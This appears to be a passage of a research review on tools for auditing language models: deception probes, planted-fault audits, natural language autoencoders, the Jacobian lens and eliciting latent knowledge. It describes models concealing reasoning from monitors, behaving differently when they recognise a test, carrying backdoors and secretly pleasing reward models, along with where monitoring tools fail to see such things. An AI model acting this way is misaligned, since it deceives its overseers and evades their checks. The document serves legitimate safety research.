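Cooney and colleagues also corrected an influential earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced this type of probe, had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. After Cooney and colleagues fixed a fault in how the code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

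### Faults that people can name

Like planted circuits, every planted behaviour in these audits began as a description that a person could write down. In AuditBench, the auditor's guess must also match that description. The benchmark therefore cannot include a fault that people have no words for, and an auditor who found one would get no credit.

This objection is less serious for behaviour than for mechanisms. A model's secret loyalty to a government would be dangerous even if nobody understood how the model implemented it, and people can describe many of the faults they fear most. An auditor who isn't told the answer also faces a harder test than a grader who recognises a familiar heatmap. In the likelihood ratio, q is small because someone who learned nothing from the model would seldom guess a specific loyalty or an aversion to AI regulation.

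But success at finding a behaviour is weak evidence that a tool can reveal an unfamiliar mechanism. The best tools in AuditBench didn't use the model's internals. The SAE tool did, but it showed the agent only the positions in the text where another language model judged that the active features had a common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues treated the rest as probable noise. They needed a filter because the raw output was too long for the agent to use, but theirs would also tend to remove a real pattern that made no sense to a reader.

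Karvonen and colleagues made a similar choice. They excluded behaviour that changed for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine being named Anna instead of Sarah after a small change to the prompt, because they didn't expect any explanation a reader could currently put into words to predict it. Including these cases didn't change their main conclusions. Their method could still be used to look for less familiar causes, since it measures whether an edit changed the behaviour without requiring anyone to explain why. Researchers could score a tool on how well it predicts which prompts will make a model misbehave, even if nobody can name what those prompts have in common. People would still have to decide what counts as misbehaviour.

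## Translating internal states into human language

The lie detector that did best on Cooney and colleagues' trained models was a language model that read the trained models' written reasoning. Written reasoning like this is becoming less reliable as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

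The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When AISI told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

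Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how networks work, but its priorities have shifted over the past year. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026) explained that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model never puts into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

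Two tools from 2026 turn a model's activations into words. They always produce words, so being able to read their output is no evidence that it is right.

### From activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several Claude models. An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study.

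The researchers give the verbaliser a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. At one place in the prompt, they insert the activation h where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a description z consisting of four or five short passages.

The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer from which h came. It reads only the description, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into a guess, ĥ, at the original. The verbaliser's reward is

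r = −|h − ĥ|²

so a description earns more if the reconstructor can get closer to h from it. The reconstructor learns at the same time, by ordinary regression. The researchers measure success by the share of variance recovered, as Korznikov and colleagues did for SAEs. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This reward doesn't require the description to be in English, or even to make sense. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore gave both parts a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated passages and described what a language model would be thinking about at the point where each one stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This training alone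 recovered 30–40% of the variance.

During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style it had learned:

objective = reward − β × D(current verbaliser ‖ verbaliser after the warm start)

where D is the KL divergence between their predictions of the next word and β sets the strength of the penalty. The finished NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance.

Requiring human readability therefore restricts which descriptions the NLA can use. The garbled runs suggest that this requirement excludes some descriptions from which the reconstructor could recover the activation well, though they don't show how much information is lost. The finished NLAs showed little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

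The warm start could also bias what the descriptions contain, because it begins with Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests for such bias by giving some NLAs deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. It calls the normal guesses "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody has ground truth for the underlying computation.

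### Changing a rhyme by editing the text

A description that merely sounds right should be no use for changing what the model does. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

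h′ = h + α|h| × Δ/|Δ|

With α large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did change the rhyme in the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku when the NLA was applied to the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

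The edited text contained the word "mouse", so Δ might just have made the model more likely to write it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

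### Identifying a state without explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reward depends only on whether a description identifies the right activation. They imagine a description with two parts. One lists apologetic words on which the state is active, such as "sorry", and the other claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list, in which case deleting the claim would not change the score. Replacing the claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. Researchers could distinguish these descriptions with an intervention, because the descriptions imply different effects on what the model writes.

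The rabbit and reward experiments are interventions, but Šekrst and Geld think the results show less than they seem to. Adding the vector for "even numbers are penalised" may work much like adding that sentence to the prompt. The experiment shows that the activation influences the choice of number, but not whether the activation is a belief about reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

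Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

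These tests concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the passage. Claims about what the model does with the input could be wrong more or less often. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text", which makes it easy to overlook this difference.

The researchers advise people to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them in other ways. This worked well for a problem that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one conversation, Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training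 data. Because the evidence for the hypothesis came from the data, the NLA was useful even if its account of the model's processing was wrong in places.

Šekrst and Geld reply that this kind of check is missing where people most need it, because there may be no document to find if a model hides an objective. They propose listing claims about what a state does separately from claims that only identify it. Researchers would edit a claim about what the state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They would label the claim a hypothesis until it passes.

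### Looking for beliefs that a model does not write down

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this recognition in Opus 4.6, even when the model's text didn't mention a test. They took the NLA's descriptions at 50 random words in each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. The NLA flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations.

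With 50 chances to raise a flag, even rare errors add up. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, the NLA would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of responses by mistake. The researchers accordingly recommend comparing these rates between conditions and not reading them as the model's degree of belief. On one blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model had openly written down.

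The rates moved as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state must track the difference between tests and real use. But the state could represent how artificial a prompt looks without any belief that a test is under way. Either state might help a monitor spot unreliable test results, but someone who wants to know whether the model is deliberately behaving well for the test needs to tell them apart.

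NLAs also did well on the model that Marks and colleagues audited, which secretly tries to please reward models. An AI agent could find the cause of this behaviour without the model's training data when it used an NLA, but not when it used SAEs. The NLA's descriptions sometimes referred to known biases of reward models or named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned about them, although the researchers had trained the NLA only on generic text.

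But the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. Its description might mention the study because the activation contains it, or because the activation contains something the verbaliser learned to associate with it. Either would help an auditor find the cause, but only the first would be an accurate report of the activation. The result also depended on the layer, as an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular biases of the model but not reward models.

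### Reading what a model is ready to say

The second tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, doesn't use a language model to write its descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the fact that a small change in an activation changes what the model is likely to write, both immediately and later. They measure this effect over 1,000 passages and average it:

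J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for all positions t′ from t onward

Here h(t) is the activation at position t in the layer under study, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position. Multiplying an activation by J, rescaling it and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would tend, on average over many contexts, to make the model write.

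For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time. This is the same kind of evidence as in the Dallas experiment, and it supports the readout much better than the fact that "spider" makes sense.

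Each token has its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. About 25 directions are usually active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations but matter a great deal for some tasks. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers measured the direction for the unstated intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. When they held the inside part fixed, swapping the outside part worked only 6% of the time.

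The NLA score measures variance, so an NLA that recovers 80% of the variance could still miss a small component that the model's decision depends on.

### Activity that the lens does not show

The lens detects activity that could lead the model to write particular words, so it reveals little about activity that affects the output in other ways. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 continues text with fixed-width lines and has to track each line's length to know where to break it. It does this well, but no numbers appear in the readout, and swapping the directions for numbers doesn't move the line breaks. Numbers do appear when the researchers ask the model how long the lines are. In one passage, swapping the directions for the forties with those for the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65.

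Words in the readout may also be irrelevant to what the model is doing. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its example of an author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish after the swap.

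The researchers call processing that doesn't depend on the J-space "automatic". With the most active J-space directions removed, the model still judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions well, but it failed at questions with several unstated steps. These results are reassuring if harmful plans need reasoning that depends on the J-space. In models with planted faults, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". However, a harmful habit that had become as automatic as inserting line breaks might leave nothing in the readout.

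Gurnee and colleagues found that SAE features outside the J-space mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe, so the 90% of variance outside it doesn't measure how alien the model is. The lens may also miss some concepts because each of its directions stands for a single token, which makes concepts that take several tokens harder to find. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise, either because the model has nothing there ready to be put into words or because the lens can't read it.

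How well the J-lens works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the older logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an activation without first multiplying it by J. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. These models are far smaller than Claude, so the result doesn't refute the findings on Claude, but it suggests that the J-lens isn't an improvement for every model.

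In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every position in the 1,000 passages equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate J for each cluster and combines these Js with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The new version also filters out tokens that the researchers consider spurious.

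They report that the J++ lens more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Scoring a lens this way requires someone to know the steps beforehand, as with "spider". Swapping can confirm that the model uses a step, so the score need not rest on human agreement alone, but it still favours lenses that find steps people can anticipate. If a cluster looks poor because its activity has no familiar name, discarding it would improve the readout but hide activity that an auditor might need to see.

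### A reporter that learns what people believe

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the underlying problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe. But the predictor may represent the theft internally, because it must account for the picture to predict the video correctly.

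The owners train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can check its answers only in cases that people understand, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in those cases. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into words, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In terms of the likelihood ratio, s and q are both 1, so a perfect score doesn't help the owners tell which reporter they have.

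Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse because training would then favour the simulator over the translator. If people label 1,000 cases and misleading camera footage causes them to mislabel 10, a perfect translator agrees with 990 labels and a perfect simulator agrees with all 1,000.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several remedies and look for a case where each would fail. For example, the owners could favour reporters that need little computation, because simulating a person should take more computation than looking up a fact. But if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, translating them could take more computation than simulating a person.

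The NLA reward partly avoids this problem because no person has to approve the description. If the predictor's activation represents the theft, a description that mentions the theft should improve the reconstruction, even if everyone believes the diamond is safe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see their audit of the model that pleases reward models as an example of eliciting latent knowledge.

The incentive may be weak, though. If what the camera shows accounted for 95% of the variance in the activation and the theft for 1%, a description that left out the theft could still recover 95%, well above the 60–80% that actual NLAs recover. The warm start also resembles training a human simulator, since Claude wrote its guesses from the text without seeing the activation. Later training can move the verbaliser away from those guesses, but the penalty discourages large departures.

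The model may also be unable to express some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. They don't know whether an NLA would find such information.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and models have different concepts, and that people should coin new words for those they need to share. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

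Researchers have taught a model new words by adding a token for each word to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent that token. They trained one word to control the length of the model's answers and another to make its answers more varied. A user could then put either word in an ordinary prompt.

People already understand length and variety, so these examples show that a model can learn a new word, not that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a model. A new word for one of Pierucci and colleagues' xeno-representations would at first be only a label. People would have to learn its use from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. Researchers could test their understanding by asking them to predict when the state will be active and what changing it will do.

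An NLA is unlikely to coin such words because the penalty keeps its output close to the English of its warm start. Some of the garbled text in the early runs may have worked like a new vocabulary that the reconstructor had learned but people had not, or it may equally have been a code with no stable meaning outside the pair of models. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same string refers to the same kind of state in new passages and whether steering with it has a consistent effect.
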